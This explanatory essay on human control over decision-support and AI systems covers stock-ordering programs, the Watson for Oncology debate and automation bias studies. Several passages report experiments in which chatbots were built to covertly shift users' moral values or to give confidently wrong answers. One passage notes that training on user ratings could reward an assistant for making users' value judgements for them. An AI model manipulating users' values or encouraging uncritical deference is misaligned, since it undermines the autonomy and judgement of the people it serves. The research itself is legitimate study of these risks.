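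Control depends on several of the other requirements on the list. A manager can't do much with a setting she doesn't understand, and if the model takes a programmer three months to alter, she doesn't control it in practice. The requirements also conflict. The stock program is more complete if it accounts for road closures, local festivals and bulk discounts, but each addition gives the manager another setting to understand.

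Little's requirements did not become part of the definition of "decision support". Konsynski and colleagues listed ten attributes that various writers had proposed as defining, including user control. They accepted only two as essential: the system supports decision-makers without replacing them, and people use it for decisions that are at least partly unstructured. A product can meet both criteria and still give its user very little control, so buyers should not infer control from the label.

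If the power to change or overrule is the only thing missing, the commissioner resembles Wiener's other patient, the one with paralysis. She knows what she wants, sees that the system is failing to deliver it, understands why, and has plenty of time, but the supplier holds the program code and the contract runs for another four years. Or she may have every right to switch the system off and nothing to put in its place, because the company disposed of the manual procedure and the people who ran it. (Those who remain may no longer have the skill.)

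Changing a system and overruling it are different powers. The finance director can change orders in all 400 stores by raising the shortage cost, but she cannot consider each order. A store manager with the right to override can correct this week's order, but the program will repeat the mistake next week. Lasting control requires someone to change the rule when managers repeatedly override it.

People also leave powers unused when nothing prompts them to use them. Ackoff found a company that decided whether to make or buy a part when it first entered stock, and then never reviewed the decision. Some of these decisions had stood for as long as twenty years. The company could have reconsidered them at any time, and Ackoff thought that in some cases it should have done so with every order.

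### Time

Wiener was prepared to grant that people can eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but he worried that they may do so too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, and by the time people can criticise it, their criticism is no longer relevant. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but has already hit it by the time he reacts.

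Whether a commissioner keeps control depends on the system's speed relative to her own. The bottle factory was slow enough to give its owner six months, but the unsold bottles still piled up faster than news of them reached him. A commissioner has enough time if she can notice a fault, decide what to do and act before the fault causes damage she cannot reverse. She can gain time by speeding up any of those steps or by slowing the system down.

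Decision-makers can also run out of time when they could examine any one item but there are too many of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer is the decision-maker, who can accept the change or send it back. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

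The company reached its target in the tenth month. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review. The typical request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. If every reviewer had kept spending the same total time on reviews, the time per changed line would have fallen to a little over a quarter of what it was.

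| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in volume | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers continued to approve about 50 per cent of requests without a comment, so the number of such approvals rose steeply. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

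Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not prove that they stopped exercising judgement. They also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Compared with other requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to receive a human review, and they took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. The study by He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but this coarse measure misses many defects and maintenance problems, and the study covers a single company with unusually generous budgets for AI tools. Its clearest result is that human review did not keep pace with the amount of code, and automated review filled the gap.

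Academic publishing may be heading the same way. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) observes that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and expects AI to end up reviewing papers that AI has written. This is a forecast in an opinion piece, with no measurements behind it. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since good prose now takes no effort to produce, and spend their time on whatever still separates good work from bad.

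A commissioner or reviewer who has every means of control except time can apply them to only a fraction of the decisions. She may still control the system as a whole if she picks that fraction well, for instance by drawing a random sample and stopping the system when the sample looks bad. But the decisions outside the sample go ahead without her judgement.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They denied that a person's presence in the process is enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person controls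 an action if the mechanism that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the facts and human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Good results are therefore not enough. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a "wolf". Testing for tracking requires asking what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different.

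Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

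Tracking makes the first of the five conditions stricter. A finance director meets that condition on the day she sets the shortage cost, but the program tracks her reasons only if its orders would change when her reasons or the facts did. A program with no field for road closures fails this test every time a road closes. Tracing adds a requirement that the five conditions lack, that the same person both understands the program and answers for it. Without this requirement, a large organisation could easily meet the five conditions through five different people.

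Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give a reason to relax the requirement about time. They argue, against some critics of autonomous weapons, that a person need not decide on each attack shortly before it happens, because people can exercise control at a distance by choosing beforehand the circumstances in which a system may operate. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, could remain under control in a lane without cyclists. By the same reasoning, the finance director could let the program order salt and light bulbs without review and not let it order strawberries. This works only if she can tell in advance which products behave predictably. For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could in practice assess everything such a judgement requires, from the presence of civilians to the robustness of the software.

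Their account concerns moral responsibility and does not guarantee anyone's autonomy at work. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of relevant people, such as designers, operators or policy-makers, but does not specify which of them. A system that responds perfectly to the finance director's reasons can therefore be under meaningful human control while the store manager has no influence on it.

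### Delegation by consent

A commissioner might reply that she doesn't need any of these conditions, because she chose freely to hand the decisions over. In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman considered the largest case of outsourcing, in which a person hands over the government of her own life. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists his paper among criticisms of autonomy and related values. Bergstra, in *Decision Taking as a Service* (2011), read it as casting doubt on outsourcing, because of human nature and because the outsourced decisions would cover so much. The two descriptions are compatible, since one can question whether running one's own life has the value people claim for it and still doubt that a human being could hand all of it to somebody else.

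The argument from consent has some force, since a decision to delegate can itself be autonomous, and people who employ accountants do not normally feel that they have lost control of their money. But an autonomous choice can leave a person with less autonomy. Someone who freely signs a contract she can never leave is still bound by it.

Bergstra's reading suggests that it matters how many of her decisions a person delegates. If she delegates only her stock orders, she still has the judgement and values to assess the arrangement, because she uses them in her other decisions. If she delegated every decision, it is unclear what she would assess it with. Bergstra also objected to the word "outsourcing". A company that outsources an activity may transfer the staff and equipment that go with it, but a person cannot transfer her own mind. At most she "outtasks" her decisions and keeps the capacity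 to make them, so she can take them back, at least for as long as she can still make them well.

It also matters which part she hands over. Bergstra divides decision-making into preparation and *taking*, the final act that puts a decision into force, and he considers organisations that do their own preparation and leave the taking to an outside service. Decision-support systems usually reverse this: the system prepares and the person takes. Bergstra's arrangement may preserve more autonomy, as defined here. A family that has compared care homes for months, agreed on what matters to their father and then let his doctor choose between the two finalists has put a good deal of its own judgement into the result, while a manager who only confirms a prepared order has put in almost none.

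Consent also means little unless it is informed. The division in Ackoff's story had consented to its stock system, and was even asking for a more expensive one, but it did not know what it was consenting to. Unless a commissioner meets the five conditions, her continuing consent mostly shows that she once agreed. If she does meet them, she can assess the system and withdraw from it, so her consent is a judgement on the system.

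### The commissioner and the daily user

Under the locked version of the stock program, the finance director can meet all five conditions while the store manager, who consented only to her job, meets none. The director sets the shortage cost, knows what it does, reads a monthly comparison of forecasts and sales, and can change the figure in an afternoon. The manager sees only the instruction "Order 100". In Eilon's terms, the director has solved her own problem of delegation by leaving the manager at the extreme where nobody delegates anything to her.

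The reverse can also happen. Suppose the director has fixed the shortage cost at £6 but lets managers edit the forecast to allow for local conditions. A manager who wants 120 units only has to raise the probability of high demand above 0.4, and the program will recommend 120. The manager's own judgement and values then determine the order, but head office's records show a store that follows every recommendation, and the director believes that her policy is in force.

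In Ackoff's division, neither side had control. The chairman could refuse to pay for new equipment but could not tell whether he should, and the managers who used the system every day did not dare to question it. The software company is harder to classify, because its chief technology officer controlled output but had much less control over how the company checked it. He set the target and got the doubling he had asked for, while reviewers had less and less time for the judgement that their approval was supposed to express. His measure counted merged requests regardless of who had reviewed them, so it could have risen every month without his learning that people were examining less of the code.

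Both can keep some control if they divide the decision deliberately. Ackoff wanted managers to help design any system they would have to use, so that they could evaluate it later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. In the chain of stores, the director could let each manager choose a shortage cost between £5 and £12. Managers could override an order by giving a one-line reason, from which the director would learn about the closed road. If each of the 400 managers overrode one order a week, she would receive about 1,700 reasons a month and would need a rule for deciding which to read.

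## How recommendations shape the values behind a decision

The value judgement behind the store manager's order in the stock example was a single figure in pounds, so she could at least have looked for it. In many systems the value judgements are harder to spot, because they lie in which options the system lists and in what order, which outcomes it measures, and how it trades one goal against another.

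*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluates a system of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge sees separate scores for the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information, including the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

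The three scores cover only what may go wrong if the person goes free, not what may go wrong if he cannot pay and stays in jail, such as losing his job. The judge can also order monitoring, drug testing or a ban on approaching someone, but the recommendation covers only the choice between bail and bond. A judge might accept every score as accurate and still reject the recommendation because she would tolerate more risk than the county does, but she can do this only if she knows that the formula has a tolerance for risk built into it.

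Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that such systems define the choice before anyone makes it. For example, they turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. Adding more options does not solve this, because a hundred options can all come from the same definition of merit. Ji relies on philosophy and individual cases, not measurements, and focuses mainly on the people a decision affects. But the official who decides about them works with the same definitions.

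### Ranking treatments by survival

Suppose a retired piano teacher has advanced cancer and her oncologist is considering three treatments. In the table, a "good" month is one she could spend at home, living much as she does now, and a "bad" month is one she would spend mostly in bed. The figures are invented.

| Treatment | Good months | Bad months | Expected survival | Value if a bad month counts as a tenth of a good one |
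|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 10 | 14 | 24 | 11.4 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 15 | 4 | 19 | 15.4 |
| Comfort care only | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12.1 |

The value of a treatment is *g* + *w* × *b*, where *g* is the number of good months, *b* is the number of bad months, and *w* is the value of a bad month relative to a good one. Ranking treatments by expected survival amounts to setting *w* at 1, so a month in bed counts as much as a month at the piano. Intensive chemotherapy then ranks first. It ties with the milder treatment when *w* is 0.5 and ranks last, behind comfort care, when *w* is below about 0.15.

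This patient tells her doctor that she would give up most of her bad months for a few more good ones. The doctor, who has watched other patients spend their last year in hospital, agrees. A program that ranks by survival nevertheless lists intensive chemotherapy first. Its facts are correct, and the doctor is free to recommend the milder treatment. But she has to explain to her colleagues, and perhaps to the patient's family, why she passed over the first option, while a doctor who follows the list has nothing to explain. If the program had set *w* at a tenth, the doctor who favoured intensive treatment would have had to explain the choice.

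The doctor can make this correction only if somebody has counted the bad months. If the clinical trials recorded only dates of death, she has just her own experience to weigh against precise survival figures.

### The debate over Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology raised this problem in practice. The program took clinical details from a patient's record, asked the doctor to check them, and returned a list of treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering, and red for not recommended. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), objected that it ranked treatments by one fixed value, the longest possible life, whatever the patient wanted. (The statistic behind the ranking was disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs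 of the cancer. A treatment can delay the cancer's return without lengthening life, so even a patient who cares only about living longer might not share the criterion.)

McDougall also objected that the system gave doctors and patients no reason to notice that the ranking involved values, so they might think the computer had worked out the right answer. She expected the reply that patients can bring in their values afterwards, when they discuss the list with the doctor. But she thought a patient's values should determine the ranking itself, not just the patient's response to somebody else's ranking. She proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by the particular patient's goals. She thought such systems could also improve on ordinary practice, in which many doctors do little to find out what their patients want.

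In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raised three objections to McDougall's argument. One was that she confused machine learning with AI, and so made Watson sound more threatening than it was. This barely weakens her argument, since a printed table ranking treatments by survival would have the same fault she found in Watson.

He also thought she underestimated the technology, because a program with enough data could account for differences between patients and would be better placed to do so than an overworked oncologist. His claim about what such systems might become is close to McDougall's own proposal, but it does not address her complaint about the ranking Watson actually produced.

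His main objection is that giving advice is different from making a decision. Watson supplies evidence that a doctor could not have gathered in the time available, and the doctor and patient then decide. He adds that framing should have been a concern long before computers were involved, because doctors have always framed choices for their patients.

The distinction between advice and decision works well for the columns of good and bad months in the table above, because people with very different values can use that evidence. It works less well for a ranking. Somebody has to give *w* a value to put the treatments in order, and if the patient's value is left out, somebody else's is used. Di Nucci ended by worrying that including the patient's point of view might make Watson's advice opaque and "not purely medical", which fits poorly with his earlier claim that Watson must take personal values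 into account. A ranking by survival is not purely medical either, so his worry better supports showing the evidence without a ranking than keeping the ranking as it was.

McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that she had never made a "technoapocalyptic" argument and repeated that such systems bring opportunities as well as risks.

Two years later, Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), used the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of rational autonomy to make the disagreement more precise. Pugh separates decisional autonomy, which concerns how a person reaches a choice, from practical autonomy, which concerns whether she can act on it. Debrabander and Mertes argued that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance,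 a coloured list could steer the piano teacher's reasoning, and a treatment that the underlying research had neglected might never become available to her.

They also related value flexibility to value-sensitive design, an established method for building human values into technology through conceptual, empirical and technical work. As an empirical test, they proposed measuring value-congruence, or how well a person's choice matches her values. Researchers already use this measure for patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that explain treatment options. A hospital could ask patients what a bad month is worth to them, then check whether those who saw a ranking chose less consistently with their answers than those who did not.

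The hospital would have to ask patients about their values before anyone saw the ranking. Suppose the ranking persuaded the piano teacher that a month in bed is worth nearly as much as any other month. Her choice of intensive chemotherapy would then match her new values, and the test would show no loss of autonomy.

### The diagnosis in "Autonomy by Design"

This possibility is central to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), which is about the person using the system, not the person affected by it. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy within a field of work into skilled competence and authentic value-formation. These correspond to competent judgement and values of one's own, except that authentic value-formation also covers how a person comes to hold those values. A system can weaken either component in one field without affecting the rest of a person's life.

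Decision-support systems threaten users' competence partly because they often give no reliable sign of failure. A radiologist can see when a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan and knows the image will be poor. Pilots learn what each warning light means. Many AI systems give no comparable signal when a case falls outside what they can handle, and they can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Buijsman and colleagues argue that users then cannot tell when to rely on the system and when to question it, so they cannot tell when their decisions no longer serve their own aims.

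One of their medical examples is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. The system examines the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. It does not take into account that the drugs were for a dog, and the score comes with no warning about this. A doctor who wants to relieve real pain could refuse the prescription and never learn that she had acted against her own priorities.

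They start from the idea that people's values change legitimately all the time. They suggest that a change is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits who she is. AI systems, they argue, can change values without the user noticing, and such changes may build up over the years. In their view this is worse than a loss of competence, because it is harder to detect and repair.

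The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. In an experiment on classifying medical images that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who had worked with a biased system repeated its errors in a later task without it. This shows that a bias can persist after the advice stops, but the bias affected how people judged images rather than what they thought mattered, and the experiment tested only one later task. In another experiment, people wrote about social media with a language model biased for or against it, and their own opinions tended to shift towards the model's. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. This is good evidence that influence can go unnoticed, though an opinion about social media is narrower than a value.

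The financial and educational cases concern competence, and neither shows a change in anyone's values. Finance professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to work without support. In an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024), cited by Buijsman and colleagues, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. The experiment did not examine long-term effects.

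The most serious claim is that small, unnoticed shifts accumulate until a professional holds values she would have rejected. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they "postulate" this. The claim that autonomy requires a person to be able to notice such changes is philosophical, and no experiment could settle it.

### Changing the estimate or changing the weights

A recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's values. Suppose a judge sets bail whenever she thinks the chance of a missed court date is above 30 per cent, and she puts this defendant's chance at 20 per cent. If a risk score persuades her that the chance is 35 per cent, she will set bail even though her threshold has not changed. She would also set bail if she kept her estimate of 20 per cent but lowered her threshold to 15 per cent after seeing three scores that all concern danger. The court record would look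 the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure what people believe separately from how they weigh it.

Green and Chen (2021) studied risk scores in pretrial and loan decisions. Ji cites their study as part of the evidence that such scores can change how decision-makers weigh evidence, confidence and responsibility. More recent experiments have tested whether conversations with language models have similar effects.

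Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other argued for the greatest overall well-being (utilitarianism). In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. The researchers estimated each person's inclination towards the two kinds of reasoning separately, so that becoming more utilitarian did not automatically count as becoming less deontological.

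Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment found that the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

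These are large effects on how people weigh competing moral considerations. But the participants in the first experiment had discussed the same dilemmas that were later used to measure their inclinations, so some of them may have remembered what they had concluded. The chatbots were also built to argue for one side, unlike most workplace systems. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also tested a chatbot built to persuade. In that study, 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and four with a neutral one. Their judgements moved in the intended direction only after the persuasive conversations, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. They did not notice the attempt to persuade them, and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Their views on punishment did not change.

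Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked whether a system could shift people's values without arguing for anything. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In the second of three rounds, some participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people reason and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other participants read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same three models. After each round, everyone completed a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them.

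Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal concerns, especially success and status, and less to their obligations to others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost vanished by the next round. People's ratings of the model did not predict how far they shifted. Because the readers' text was also AI-generated, the experiment measures the effect of conversation rather than the full effect of using AI.

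A shift in values that fades within one task is probably harmless for most purposes. It matters more when a choice cannot be reversed, because the values active at the moment of choice affect the decision. For example, an oncologist whose priorities shift while she discusses a case with a language model may sign a treatment order before her usual priorities return.

Other evidence counts against strong effects on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser. The chatbots also gave more facts and stated their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the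 three groups. People can report changed priorities on a questionnaire without changing what they do with money, so experiments on stated values should not replace evidence about real decisions.

### Value judgements in everyday use of Claude

Experiments show what can happen when researchers assign people to a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask for on their own, by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time.

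Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. They usually could not see a person's real values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. For value judgements, they rate the potential as severe if a user systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant, and as absent if the assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.

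Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01 per cent. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer.

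The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who came back to say she regretted sending a message the assistant had written. They found such signs for actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, for beliefs in 0.048 per cent, and for value judgements in none. The last result is weak evidence that no values shifted, because the method detects harm only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. It would miss someone who had adopted the assistant's values without noticing.

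The study has other limits. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation. A Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. The scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree about whether a case was mild or moderate. The conversations also come from consumers, many of them asking about their private lives, so the rates provide little evidence about judges or oncologists.

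User ratings give reason to doubt that customers will demand better systems. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trained its assistant only on such ratings could reward it for making people's value judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may simply like to defer.

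### Colleagues, textbooks and rules

Other people helped shape oncologists' values before computers began to rank treatments. A trainee learns from senior colleagues how much suffering a few extra months of life can justify, and a hospital's guidelines may rank treatments by survival. Sharma and colleagues observe that doctors can likewise disempower patients, because doctors control access to drugs and shape how patients understand their own health. A system's influence on values is therefore not enough reason to object to it. If the printed guideline already ranked treatments by survival, a program that displays the same ranking does little to reduce the oncologist's autonomy further.

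Concealment can make a system's influence worse. An oncologist can allow for the temperament of a colleague she knows, but she can't allow for a ranking's criterion if it isn't stated. However, people are often unaware of human influence too, and disclosure may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues cite research on biased writing assistants in which warnings did not reduce the effect on people's attitudes. Telling the oncologist that the ranking counts a month in bed the same as a healthy month would probably help her more than telling her that it "reflects value judgements".

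Uniform recommendations matter because they remove disagreements that would have revealed a value judgement. A patient who seeks a second opinion may discover that the advice depends on such a judgement if her two oncologists weigh months of poor health differently. If both start from the same program, she may hear the same answer twice and take it for confirmation. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three competing companies moved people's priorities in closely similar directions, though the participants' values and advice did not become detectably more alike. Uniformity can also be good, because patients with the same illness and the same wishes should not get different treatment because of their doctors' temperaments. The objection applies when a system uses the same weight for every patient although it ought to vary with the patient.

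The chance to contest a recommendation probably matters most, because a person who can question the weights can also uncover a hidden criterion or depart from a common one. Language models make this easier than Watson's coloured list did, since an oncologist can ask one to rank the treatments again with bad months weighted at a tenth. This ease is also a risk, because an assistant that gives way to every objection doesn't test a person's values as a good colleague does by sometimes holding out. People may want some resistance. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants facing a dilemma most often chose to consult an AI adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite decision. They did so in 40 per cent of cases, against 31 per cent for an adviser that agreed with them on both counts.

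An institution can also deter people from challenging a recommendation, even when the software allows them to. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted. A doctor may know exactly why the score is wrong about the patient with the dog, and believe that relieving his pain matters more than the remaining risk, but still decide not to act on that belief because she fears these penalties.

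## Following advice that is wrong

The doctor who follows NarxCare out of fear for her licence knows that the score is wrong, but people also follow wrong advice because they don't notice the error. This is automation bias, which takes two forms. A pharmacist makes an error of commission if she dispenses the dose the system recommends even though the patient's open chart shows failing kidneys. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no wrong recommendation that someone followed.

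The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links automation bias to autonomy, arguing that the bias discourages people from reasoning and checking, which weakens their competence and can make their judgement less authentically their own. A wrong decision alone doesn't prove that this has happened, because a careful person who relies on a good adviser will sometimes go wrong too. It therefore matters in each experiment what other information participants could have checked and how well they would have done without the advice.

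### Students, pilots and false alarms

By the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had found that people who work with automated aids make both kinds of error. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people without an aid would miss the same events. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

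The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on six other occasions. Skitka reports in *Automation*, her account of the research for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although instruments on the same screen contradicted those directions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

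The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. The aid itself was right on 88 events. Students who had it failed on about five of those but got between five and six of the other 12 right, and because these differences nearly cancelled out, their score was close to the aid's.

Professional pilots did no better with a false fire alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

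Skitka tested another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, to see whether a second person in the cockpit would reduce errors. The pairs followed as many wrong directions and missed as many unannounced events as the individuals. Students who had been told about these two errors followed fewer wrong directions than those given ordinary training (2.59 of six against 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

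### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a surveyor values a house at £300,000, a program then suggests £340,000, and she settles on £310,000. She has moved £10,000 of the £40,000 towards the program, so her weight of advice is 0.25. At 0 she would have ignored the program, and at 1 she would have adopted its figure. (If the two figures agree from the start, the measure is undefined.)

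A high weight is not necessarily a fault. Assume that neither the surveyor nor the program tends to value houses too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The combination with the smallest expected squared error then gives the advice a weight of

h² ÷ (h² + a²)

where *h* is the standard deviation of her errors, roughly their typical size, and *a* is that of the program's. If her errors are typically £30,000 and the program's £15,000, the best weight is 0.8 and she should have said £332,000. She trusted herself more than her record justified. But the best weight is still below 1, because her own visit to the house tells her something. The combined estimate has a typical error of about £13,400, against £15,000 for the program alone. And if she found damp in the cellar that the program has no data on, the average record of either is a poor guide to this house.

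When the answer is a choice, the simplest measure is how often people agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, counts every answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias, but a resident might have made the same mistake without the advice. A stricter measure is how often people who were right before they saw the wrong advice gave up their answer. This requires researchers to record a first answer, which may alter the result because people may defend an answer they have committed to.

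### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

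| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the readings affected no patients. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but does not measure how often this happens in screening. The students in the cockpit study had infallible gauges in front of them, whereas a mammogram leaves room for doubt. This difference matters for autonomy because a beginner who has found ten suggestions in a row convincing has some reason to trust the eleventh over her own eyes. Her wrong rating could therefore come from reasonable trust as well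 as from a failure to look.

A small eye-tracking study of errors of omission separates the two better. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, Sánchez reports, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The missing prompts seem to have changed where the readers looked, before they had anything to weigh. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

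### Trials with language models

A language model gives advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and people can choose whether to ask for it. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

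Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Many of those who did would probably have missed the puzzle without AI, so the figure sounds much worse than a loss of 15 points. Rates of agreement with wrong advice should therefore be compared with how people perform unaided.

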